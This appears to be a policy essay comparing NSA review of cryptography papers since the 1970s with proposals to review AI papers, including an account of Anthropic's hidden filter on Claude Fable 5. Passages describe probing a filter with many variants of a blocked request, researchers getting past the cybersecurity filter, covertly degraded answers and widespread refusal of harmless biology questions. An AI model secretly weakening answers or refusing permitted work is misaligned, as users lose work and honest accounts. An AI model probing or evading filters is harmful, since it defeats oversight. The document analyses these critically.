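Suppose a chain has ten uncertain steps. If each step has a probability of 1/4, about one pair in a million follows the whole chain. If each has a probability of 1/16, about one pair in a trillion does, and the attacker needs far more data. A designer who knows the attack will choose tables that make every useful chain improbable. Anyone who reads that design rule learns that differences matter and can look for likely ones in other ciphers.

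According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), some of the NSA's changes seem to have strengthened DES against differential cryptanalysis, which was not widely known at the time. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, said in 1994 that the company had known of the attack by 1974. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design rules secret because they would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. Academics did not learn of the attack until about 1990, when Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it. Secrecy may therefore have preserved an American advantage for about 15 years, though outsiders can't know which other governments had found the attack independently.

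It also made the NSA's role hard to judge. IBM's early version had a 128-bit key, and the final standard had a 56-bit key. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) found from declassified documents that the NSA had tried to get IBM to go from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 56-bit key left 1/256 as many as a 64-bit key would have. In 1979 Inman publicly denied that the agency had tampered with the standard to weaken it. The NSA had pushed for a weaker key and, it seems, for stronger tables, but without the design rules the public had no good way to tell which changes helped. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated, but its full study was classified too, and the public got only an unclassified summary, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*.

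The NSA later tried to offer the public a strong cipher while keeping its design secret. The cipher, Skipjack, was part of a government telephone-security chip announced in 1993, and the whole algorithm was classified. A few invited experts examined Skipjack and were satisfied, but they had too little time for a complete investigation (ACM, 1994). Matthew Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories then used public material to find a way around the feature meant to let the police listen in. His result concerned a different part of the system from Skipjack, but the experts' review had not settled whether the system worked as promised.

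### Threats, secrecy orders and grants

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people agree on a secret key even when others can overhear everything they send. The NSA acknowledged that they had used no classified material, but according to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, it regarded their technique as classified anyway. Hellman had tried to avoid a conflict by asking NSA staff which research areas he should stay out of. They refused to tell him, presumably because a list of sensitive topics would have been valuable to a foreign government.

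In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published some of this work and was about to hold a conference on related subjects. He warned that the IEEE and its authors might be breaking arms export law. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. Inman denied that the agency was behind the letter, and a Senate committee agreed that Meyer had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but advised Hellman to present his students' papers for them, since a long court case would be harder on a young researcher. Hellman did so in October, and the government took no action. The Justice Department later concluded, in an internal memorandum that Pierce cites, that using the arms rules to restrain cryptography papers was unconstitutional.

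Patent law gave the government a firmer legal basis for restricting disclosure. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and his university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him not to disclose the principles of the invention to anyone except federal agents, under threat of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The letter gave no reason, end date or route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. After widespread protests, the government withdrew the order against Davida in June 1978 and the one against the engineers in October.

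Such orders were easy to issue and hard to contest. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) found that each order was based on an agency head's opinion that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security". Agencies had delegated this judgment to much lower-ranking staff. The Patent Office could do little more than point out that someone had already published the invention. An advisory board for the armed services had requested more than 41,000 orders over 40 years, and no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate.

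The NSA could intervene earlier by reviewing grant proposals. In 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF) agreed to send it cryptography proposals for comment, but said it wouldn't accept an unexplained recommendation against funding. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA, a widely used public-key cipher, because it thought publishing the probable results would seriously damage national security. The NSF funded both anyway. Adleman's grant required him to show the NSF any potentially classifiable results before publishing them, and to wait up to 60 days for a decision. Rivest's university objected to this wording and negotiated a different version.

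### Inman's case and the voluntary system

Inman was at first puzzled that academics wanted to work on ciphers. Governments bought nearly all encryption equipment in the 1970s, and the only other early customers he knew of were drug dealers. He went to California to ask, and learned that the Stanford researchers expected businesses to need computer protection that the government wouldn't provide. He still feared that foreign countries would adopt the new ciphers. An internal panel gave him three options: do nothing, seek a law, or persuade companies and academics to cooperate. He apparently first sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but Congress and the Carter administration wanted fewer controls, and the bill had no chance of passing.

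Inman turned to persuasion. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group first considered compulsory review of every paper on cryptography, with the NSA defining the term. It rejected this partly because its members, who had no security clearances, couldn't judge how much secrecy the country needed. In 1981 it proposed a trial of voluntary review instead, which Wallerstein describes:

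- **What to submit.** The NSA would choose the research areas after consulting the technical societies, and invite authors to send in manuscripts.
- **When.** Authors would submit a paper to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The NSA was to answer "promptly", with no fixed number of days.
- **What the NSA could ask for.** It could propose changes, deletions or delays, and would explain its reasons "to the extent feasible".
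- **Appeal.** An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
- **Force.** Neither authors nor publishers had to take part or follow the advice.

The proposal set out a procedure but almost no criteria. It specified who would choose the subjects, but not how serious or likely a harm had to be before the NSA should object. Outsiders would have held a majority on the appeal committee, which was an improvement on the secrecy orders. But the committee would have had no written standard to apply, and the author might not have known why the NSA had objected.

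Davida was the only member to refuse, and he wrote a minority report against any restraints. He argued that reviewers would struggle to distinguish basic research from knowledge directly applicable to a working system. The history of DES supports his argument, since a general fact about how differences pass through tables was both basic mathematics and a way to attack real ciphers. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a first step toward a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

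A study for the Commerce Department in the same year came closer to stating a test. In *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, Walling, Parker and Wood (1981) wanted the government not to apply the arms rules to scientific talks and papers. They would have allowed secrecy orders only where the government had shown that the threat from disclosure exceeded the social, economic and technical benefits. But their study was unclassified, so they examined the benefits of public cryptography and left out the threat to American intelligence. Anyone who tried to apply their test without a security clearance would also have had to leave out that threat.

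### How many papers the NSA stopped

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the new procedure. It judged that two had implications for national security, and everyone involved was satisfied with how those cases ended. Wallerstein, who gives these figures, drew on an article, a memorandum from the NSF and briefings by Hellman, Rivest and Howard Rosenblum of the NSA. He doesn't say who counted the papers, or whether the two papers were cut or delayed or the agency was convinced that they were harmless.

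Two papers out of 46 is about 4%. Even if the 46 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.5% to 15%. The sample wasn't random, because authors chose whether to submit. The figures therefore leave out any authors who stayed away because they expected trouble, or who had already decided against writing a sensitive paper.

Only general statements are available for later years. The National Research Council wrote in 1996 that the NSA had asked for only a few changes and that the system seemed to have had no lasting chilling effect on academic research. Sources disagree on how long the system lasted. The National Research Council described it as still in effect, while Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the NSA used it for a decade and that Inman recalled it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Pierce had already called it a failure in 1984.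 These accounts could all be right if the procedure officially remained in effect while fewer and fewer authors used it, but nobody seems to have published a full list of papers submitted, changed or withheld.

Disputes also arose outside the system. Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented in 1977, wrote a paper on codes at Xerox. Xerox agreed to hold it back after the NSA objected, but other researchers already had copies, and one recipient distributed it on the internet. According to MDWiki's *George Davida*, the *New York Times* reported the paper's release in August 1989 and quoted Davida as saying that the NSA "has bullied the academic community".

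The NSA had its own complaints about voluntary review. Authors sent papers to journals and the agency at the same time, so referees could read a dangerous result before the agency had finished reviewing it. The agency worried most that a "blockbuster" paper, one containing a radical breakthrough, might get past review. It flagged so few papers in the first two years that no one could tell whether the system would have caught such a paper, or whether its author would have agreed to withhold it.

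### Mistakes in both directions

The clearest false positive came from the patent system. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove that they know a secret without revealing anything else about it. A bank card could use one to identify itself to a cash machine without revealing anything that could be used to impersonate the card later. Adi Shamir and his colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel designed a practical scheme of this kind and applied for an American patent. In January 1987, at the Army's request, the Patent Office ordered them to keep the scheme secret.

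The inventors were not Americans, had done the work in Israel, and had already lectured about it in several countries, so the order could no longer keep the method secret. The method also protected people against fraud. The Army's reviewers seem to have judged it by its subject without finding out who already knew about it. According to an account that the mathematician Susan Landau published in 1988, the government withdrew the order within days of the news spreading among researchers. The NSA, the agency that understood cryptography best, appears to have helped get it withdrawn.

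By its own standards, the NSA had also missed the most important proposal of the period. Before 1977 it reviewed and approved an application from Rivest to the NSF, and Rivest used the money in developing RSA, which went on to protect most encrypted internet traffic. According to the internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, the proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". The NSA had more expertise in cryptography than any other reviewer, but Rivest had not yet discovered RSA when he applied. After *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, the inventors received 7,000 requests for their technical report.

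It is unclear whether missing RSA was a mistake for the country. Inman later said that foreign governments and others adopted the new ciphers much more slowly than he had expected, so the damage to intelligence was smaller than he had feared. After foreign hackers stole parts of the F-35 fighter's design, he said that if he were deciding again, he would want to know how quickly academics could provide good ciphers for private companies. Hellman came to regret how he had argued. He said that in the heat of the dispute he had followed his ego instead of working out what was right, although he would still have done most of the same things.

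### The pause of late 2026

The NSA now faces researchers who use AI to look for weaknesses in encryption. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer ciphers designed to withstand quantum computers.

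Accounts differ on whether the companies paused the research, as the administration had asked. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had. A Reuters story of 6 December, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed people who said all three had. Both said Google's cryptography research had almost stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The Anthropic and OpenAI statement of 5 December describes tighter security and new safeguards to stop the companies' models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography, but does not mention a pause.

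The Reuters sources also described rules that the NSA was considering and had shown to the companies. Under these rules, people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The NSA would see any significant code-breaking finding first. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. It noted that governments have rarely used security clearances to restrict theoretical science.

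These rules would apply much earlier in the research process than the voluntary system of 1981 did. The NSA would control who may do the research and what they may ask a model, before anyone has written a paper. According to one source, some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own results once the government classified them.

Goldwasser, now a professor at MIT, objected to this extension from publishing to research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, especially when people need time to fix them, but opposes slowing the discoveries themselves. People trust a cipher because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, so a pause in attacks also delays the evidence that the replacements are sound. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries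 will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument about testing is standard among cryptographers, and the two companies repeat it in their statement.

Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that industry leaders and independent experts have also insisted that research controls would harm national security. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If the lag in code-breaking is about as long, the pause has used up most of the American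 lead. But the lag might be longer there, and the officials fear that stolen American results could shorten it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sided with the government on this point, saying that it was right to decide who sees such work and when.

On 30 November, Anthropic published new AI-discovered attacks on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum ciphers. Goldwasser judged that the main attack could threaten today's systems only with quantum computers far more powerful than any available. But Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods and the exact discovery dates for the other weaknesses, which affect cryptography already protecting the internet. A rule against papers on cryptanalysis would have treated both sets of results the same. The companies and the government seem to have considered the effects of publishing each instead, and cryptographers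 could start checking the lattice results immediately.

### What carries over to AI papers

AI research has the same basic difficulty as cryptography. Cipher designers have to understand attacks, just as alignment researchers who change how a model learns have to understand what makes training work. In both fields, a general explanation can help people on either side. For example, designers used the induction-heads paper to build H3. Davida's objection to separating basic from applied research therefore applies almost unchanged to interpretability.

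A reviewer in either field may also be unable to explain a decision without giving away the secret. The NSA wouldn't tell Hellman which subjects to avoid, and promised to give authors its reasons only as far as feasible. A public record of requests to cut material from AI papers would, like detailed public criteria, show developers which findings mattered most.

The numbers from 1982 are a poor guide to reviewing AI papers. Wallerstein warned against applying the cryptography model elsewhere, because the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and published fewer than 100 papers a year. Few of those papers caused trouble. The leading AI conferences each receive thousands of submissions. More importantly, the NSA asked for very little, so researchers lost almost nothing by cooperating. A body that tried to stop most new methods of training AI models would be asking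 many authors to give up their main result, and the experience of 1982 provides no evidence about whether they would agree.

A delay also achieves more in cryptography than in AI, because engineers can use the time to replace a weak cipher. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, plan to finish moving their own systems to stronger ciphers in the first half of 2027. There is no comparable fix for a cheaper way to train AI models.

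The NSA's greatest advantage as a reviewer was its secret knowledge. It had its own cryptographers, knew many attacks that academics didn't, and could check whether a published weakness affected a cipher that it used or whose messages it was reading. It could therefore estimate a paper's effect much better than the author could. In AI, a few companies hold most of the equivalent knowledge, so a government reviewer would start without this advantage.

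Secret knowledge also made the NSA harder to trust, because the agency had an interest in the result. It wanted Americans to have good ciphers but didn't want foreigners to have ciphers it couldn't break, and the public had no way to check which aim was behind a given request. If the NSA saw new weaknesses first in 2026, the same doubt would arise, because it could exploit them before warning anyone. Its public warning in December is some evidence that it chose defence this time. An AI company advising on a competitor's paper would have a similar conflict of interest.

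## How often reviewers would be wrong, and who could do the work

No public record shows how many of the NSA's judgements about cryptography papers were correct, and nobody has measured the accuracy of such judgements for AI papers. A hypothetical example can still show which numbers determine whether review does more good than harm.

### An invented year of submissions

Suppose a review body receives 10,000 general AI papers and 1,000 safety papers in a year. In each group, 2% of papers (the base rate) contain a dangerous capability insight. Reviewers catch 80% of the dangerous papers in both groups. They wrongly flag 10% of the harmless general papers and 20% of the harmless safety papers, because more safety papers are borderline.

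| | General papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous | 200 | 20 |
| Dangerous, flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Dangerous, missed | 40 | 4 |
| Harmless, flagged | 980 | 196 |
| All flags | 1,140 | 212 |
| Share of flags that are right | 14% | 7.5% |

These reviewers are fairly accurate, yet six out of seven of the general papers they flag are harmless, as are more than nine out of ten of the safety papers. Harmless papers outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1, so even a low error rate on the harmless ones produces many false flags.

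The share of flags that are right depends heavily on the base rate. If 10% of the safety papers were dangerous, 80 of 260 flags (31%) would be right. If 0.5% were dangerous, only 4 of 203 flags (2%) would be right. Nobody knows the true base rate. Barnett's catalogue lists 36 innovations behind two leading models, while each big conference receives thousands of papers. This suggests that a base rate of 2% may be too high, but companies don't disclose everything they use.

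### When a flag justifies a restriction

It can still make sense to restrict a paper that is probably harmless, if releasing a dangerous one would do much more damage. Let p be the chance that a paper is dangerous, B the loss from withholding a harmless paper, and H the harm from releasing a dangerous one, after subtracting any good it would also do. Publishing the paper costs p × H on average, and restricting it costs (1 − p) × B. Restricting is therefore better when

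p × H > (1 − p) × B, or p > B/(B + H).

If H is nine times B, the cutoff is 10%. A flagged general paper has a 14% chance of being dangerous, so the body should restrict it. A flagged safety paper has a 7.5% chance, so the body should publish it. In total, restricting the flagged general papers prevents 160 × 9B = 1,440B of harm and loses 980B of benefit, while restricting the flagged safety papers prevents 144B and loses 196B. With these numbers, the body would do better to publish every safety paper without review, even though 20 of them are dangerous.

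Restricting flagged safety papers is worthwhile when H is more than about 12 times B. Above 196 times B, it is worth restricting even the safety papers that reviewers have passed, since 4 of those 788 are dangerous. The reviewers' opinions affect the best decision only when H is between these two values. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone may put H far above the upper value, and someone who welcomes faster progress may put it below the lower one. Neither would need reviewers to decide what to restrict, so better reviewers wouldn't bring them to agree.

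The rule also assumes that restricting a paper prevents all of its harm. If another team would publish the same insight within a few months, H should count only the harm from those months, and the cutoff rises. B may also differ between safety papers and general ones. If safety research is so scarce that losing a harmless safety paper is twice as bad as losing a general one, the cutoff for safety papers rises from 10% to 18%.

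A milder order has a lower cutoff. If cutting an appendix loses a third as much value as withholding the paper and removes all the danger, the cutoff for that order is 1/28, or 3.6%. A flagged safety paper with a 7.5% chance of being dangerous would then qualify.

The body could also review fewer safety papers. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 papers change how a model learns, where the overlap with capability is clearest, and these include 15 of the 20 dangerous ones. With the same reviewers, 12 of the 69 flags in this group would be correct, or 17%, which is above the 10% cutoff. Among the other 700 papers, 4 of 143 flags would be correct, or under 3%. The body could publish those 700 unread and review only the 300 selected by subject, then decide which of them to restrict based on their effect.

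### How often two committees agree

Requiring two reviewers to flag a safety paper independently before the body restricts it could remove many false positives. Joint flags would catch 64% of the dangerous papers and 4% of the harmless ones, so about a quarter of them (13 of 52) would be right. The body would miss about seven dangerous papers instead of four, but restricting the flagged ones would now be worthwhile. This only works if the reviewers make different mistakes, and two reviewers who don't know what companies do in secret will often make the same one.

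NeurIPS has twice tested how far reviewers agree on an easier question, whether a paper is good enough to accept. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 43 of them, or 26%. When the conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers in 2021, the committees disagreed on 23%. Because NeurIPS accepts fewer than a quarter of its submissions, this meant that one committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Committees accepting papers at random, at the same acceptance rate, would have disagreed on about 35%.

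If each paper had a correct decision, one committee must have been wrong on each of the 23% of papers where the two disagreed, so their average error rate was at least half of that, or 11.5%. This makes error rates of 10% to 20% seem plausible for the invented example, but it doesn't establish them, because the committees were judging quality and had to make many close decisions for a limited number of places. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong, since both could pass a dangerous paper for the same bad reason.

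Cortes and Lawrence later found that, among the 2014 papers the conference accepted, reviewers' quality scores did not correlate with citations about seven years later. This comes closer to testing whether reviewers can predict a paper's effects, although citations measure attention from other researchers, not compute saved. A review body couldn't run the same check on the papers it withheld, because nobody could cite them.

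### Predicting which ideas will work

A reviewer of AI papers also needs some sense of which methods work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested this by presenting two research ideas, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asking which would perform better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, 25 human experts were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing.

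An AI system did better, scoring 64.4% on the language-processing ideas and 77% on the full test set. It combined a version of GPT-4.1 trained for the task with a program that looked up related papers. On unpublished ideas, including some that another AI had generated, it scored 63.6%. That figure is the most relevant to reviewers, who have to judge findings that aren't yet in the literature. Ordinary models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing, even with the same search program, but o3 dates from early 2025 and is far behind today's models.

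More training data for such systems now exists. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards, labelled the winner in each pair, and used the pairs to train a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

These studies test predictions made before anyone has run the experiment, while a reviewer of a finished manuscript can read the results. The experts' poor score is therefore most worrying for review at the start of a project, which Conjecture practises and Scher proposes. It suggests that a coordinator who labels a project secret or public on the first day may have little idea whether it will work. A reviewer of a finished paper has to decide whether a gain will hold at a larger scale, whether it will help general-purpose systems and whether companies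 already have it. Neither study tests these judgments. Choosing the better of two ideas is also a different skill from finding the 2% of papers that are dangerous.

### What biology journals caught

Biology journals have the most experience screening manuscripts for dual use. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the American Society for Microbiology began checking papers submitted to its journals for information that could help someone make a weapon. Of the roughly 14,000 manuscripts it received in 2002, a few hundred concerned pathogens on a government list and got a special check. The society sent two of those for further review.

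That is about one paper in 7,000, while the reviewers in the invented example flag more than one in ten. Such screening clearly placed little burden on most authors. It is much harder to tell whether it worked, because the figures leave out dangerous papers that nobody noticed. Many other journals had no formal screening. When David Resnik and colleagues surveyed 155 biomedical journals for a study published in 2011, fewer than one in ten had a written dual-use policy, and about 6% had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years.

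Biologists have also disagreed about papers that everyone knew to be sensitive. In 2011, the US biosecurity board asked for cuts to two papers on H5N1 bird flu. In March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts and new information, it voted unanimously to publish one in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other. The members had months to consider two papers, and they feared a specific disease. A reviewer of AI papers would have much less time for each one and would have to predict a less definite harm.

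The microbiologists could also start from a list of dangerous organisms. An AI reviewer has no equally reliable first filter, because a method that saves compute could appear in a paper on almost any part of training.

### The hidden filter in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has tried to separate frontier AI development from other AI research on a large scale, although it filtered requests to a model rather than papers. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable public model. Anthropic disclosed in the system card, a 319-page document on the model's safety, that it would limit the model's usefulness for "frontier LLM (large language model) development". *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the passage, which gives as examples building software for the main stage of training, spreading training across many machines, and designing AI chips.

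Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less well. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activity or slightly adjust its weights without the user knowing. For cybersecurity and biology requests, the company told users when it passed them to a weaker model. It estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

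An average over all traffic is a poor measure of how often the limits affect AI researchers. If the affected organizations sent 1% of all requests, for example, the limits would apply to 3% of their requests. The estimate also doesn't show how many of the flagged requests were about frontier development. Even if none were, Anthropic would have wrongly limited only about 3 in every 10,000 requests.

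*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that almost none of the writer's friends in safety research could tell whether their work would trigger the filter, so they were extremely hesitant to use the model. Many of them train models or study how models work internally, which is close to frontier development. Their hesitation could slow safety research even if the filter never flagged a request. Users also couldn't report mistakes they couldn't see, so Anthropic lost the complaints that had helped it improve earlier filters.

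The backlash came within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included both open-source researchers and safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. By the night of 10 June, the company had apologized, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but made it visible. In its apps, flagged requests would go to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and users would see a notice. Programs that contacted the model directly would receive a refusal and a reason.

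### Why the visible version made more mistakes

Anthropic said it had chosen a hidden filter partly to avoid false positives. In a statement to developers, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company explained that a visible filter has to be more robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one "can be targeted more narrowly". In the full statement, posted by frb1 in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic warned that the visible filter would cause more false positives until the company improved it.

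*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes how an attacker can probe a filter by sending many versions of a forbidden request, seeing which ones are blocked, and using the results to write the next batch. To stop this, the developer has to block requests that merely resemble forbidden ones. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says the company put robustness and coverage first so that it could launch sooner, and would improve precision later.

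Publication review would resemble the visible version, because authors know when a reviewer has stopped their paper. They could reword it and try again, but they would get far fewer attempts with a human reviewer who takes weeks than an attacker gets with an automatic filter. A written explanation would help authors fix a problem, or hide it if they are dishonest.

A filter switched one commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* to Opus 4.8 while they were checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper and asking the model to fix it. This is a single anecdote, and exactly what triggered the filter is unknown, but it seems to have reacted to the paper's subject even though the paper was already public.

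### The later figures

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published an error rate for this filter. Its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, says only that the company measured "low volumes of false positives" in the category as of September 2026. Its help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, places the category among those with the lowest false-positive rates. The company is confident enough to charge for requests it refuses in this category, even when the model hasn't produced any output.

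Most flags can be wrong even when the false-positive rate is low. In the invented example, a 10% false-positive rate left 86% of the flags on general papers wrong. Requests about frontier development are probably a much smaller share of traffic than 2%, so the rate would have to be very low for most flags to be right.

The term "false positive" is also ambiguous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity filter to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". This follows the cutoff rule, since the company accepts many small losses to avoid a rare large one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 describes false positives as uses that the filter "is not intended to block", which seems to exclude the harmless requests in the margin. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology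 safeguards* (2026) counts requests in the margin as false positives. It is unclear which definition applies to the September claims about AI development. A public review body that used the narrower definition could report a low error rate while deliberately restricting many harmless papers.

The margin tends to grow after a publicized miss. In June, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's cybersecurity filter and had the model identify software flaws. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, but it still trained a stricter filter, which blocks the method in over 99% of cases and flags harmless coding more often. A review body would probably face similar pressure after letting through one dangerous paper, and researchers whose harmless papers it then restricted would be much less visible.

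Better rules can reduce errors a lot. Fable 5 launched with a filter that blocked almost all biology requests. An Understanding AI reporter asked "What is protein?" and was sent to a weaker model, though the same question soon got a normal answer (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, the new filter sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

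But the filter still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't rely on Fable 5 for their research. The new rules mostly helped people whose questions were far from what the filter is meant to block. In AI, the equivalent would be to clear most evaluations of finished models while still treating new alignment training methods as suspect. A review body that sees 1,000 safety papers a year would also learn more slowly than Anthropic, which could learn from a very large number of requests and complaints.

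Filters can also obstruct the evaluation work that a publication rule is supposed to spare. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testers couldn't fully evaluate the model. It refused about 35% of one set of long tasks. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 56% when refusals counted as failures. Most of the flagged questions were scientific, so this is more evidence about the biology and cybersecurity filters than about the one on AI development. Still, the testers were trying to find out what a powerful new model could do, and because of the filters they ended up measuring a mixture of two models.

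### Who knows what companies already know

No reviewer knows everything that developers can already do. University researchers know the published work but not the companies' secret methods. Company engineers know their own employer's methods but can only guess at a competitor's. Former employees know some of these methods, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly and they may have signed confidentiality agreements.

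The potential reviewers who know most also have the strongest interest in the decision. Anthropic said the Fable 5 filter was meant to avoid speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. In the same passage, it noted that its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company also said it wanted to preserve the American lead in chips and the software that runs on them. The current developer guide describes the category as requests that could help with "the development of competing AI models" and cites the company's commercial terms without mentioning danger.

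A filter against dangerous acceleration and a filter against competitors would block many of the same requests, so outsiders can't infer a company's motive from what its filter blocks. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the hidden version looked far more like a way to protect Anthropic's market position than a safety measure. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research, so the frontier would keep moving while the company's lead grew. He proposed instead that everyone except the leading company be allowed to use its top model for such research.

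Anthropic's position is coherent if its safeguards are better than those of the developers it slows down, but the company judges both its own safeguards and everyone else's.

A review body could limit such conflicts of interest by asking company engineers only whether their employer already uses a method, and leaving the decision to independent reviewers. It could also ask several companies, whose interests would differ depending on whether they had the method, and penalize false answers.

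The drawback is that the body can't ask a company whether it already knows a finding without revealing it. If a university group discovered how to cut training compute to a third, its paper might go unpublished after engineers at the companies with the most compute had read its main result. The body would have to isolate these advisers from their colleagues who train models, and the advisers would become less useful the longer they were isolated.

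Reviewing would also take a lot of expert time. If two experts each spent four hours on every paper, the 11,000 papers in the invented example would take 88,000 hours, or about 49 people working full time for a year. Reviewers would need to understand current training methods well enough to spot a valuable new one, and AI companies would pay them highly to use the same skill on the companies' own models.

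### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems could do much of the first reading. The forecasting system from 2025 already beat human experts at picking the better of two ideas. AI systems could help most with checking whether a finding is already public, because they can compare a manuscript with thousands of published papers and public code far faster than a person can. They wouldn't know a company's secret methods unless the company supplied them.

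Using one model for every paper would also make the errors less independent. If it misjudges one interpretability paper, it may misjudge similar ones in the same way, and a second reading by the same model would rarely correct the mistake. Authors with access to the model could test their drafts on it before submitting them, to learn what gets past it.

Confidentiality is another problem. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic kept prompts and answers for 30 days, which would have exposed the foundation's private questions. A review body that sent unpublished manuscripts to a company's model could likewise give that company capability insights. It could avoid this by running a small model on its own computers, like the one with 8 billion weights, but the model's judgement would probably be weaker.

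The body might not be able to use the best public model anyway. Fable 5's filters check uploaded files as well as the user's question, so a reviewer who uploaded a manuscript on spreading training across many machines might be switched to a weaker model. This would happen most often with the papers that need the most careful reading. The body could ask for unrestricted access, but it would then depend on a favour from a company whose papers it reviews.

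A very good AI reviewer would also be dangerous, because a program that reliably picked out the methods that save compute would help developers as much as reviewers. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* suggests using its system as a reward model to train other AI systems to come up with better research ideas. The review body would have to keep its AI reviewer secret, so outside researchers could not check how often it was wrong.

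## Written criteria tried on sample papers

Any reviewer, human or AI, needs a rule to apply. Here are five candidates, worded as a reviewer might read them:

1. **Intent.** Publish a paper if its authors' main aim is to reduce the risks of AI. Restrict any other paper that would help developers build more capable systems.
2. **Subject.** Restrict any paper that presents a new way to train or design general-purpose AI. Publish the rest.
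3. **Measured gain.** Have the authors train a model with and without their method, using the same compute. Restrict the paper if matching the result without the method would take at least 1.5 times as much compute.
4. **Weighing.** Estimate how much publication would reduce the risks of AI and how much it would speed up AI progress. Restrict the paper if the acceleration would do more harm than the safety benefit does good.
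5. **Separable detail.** Publish the finding and the evidence for it. Withhold the recipe, meaning whatever a developer would need to reproduce a capability gain.

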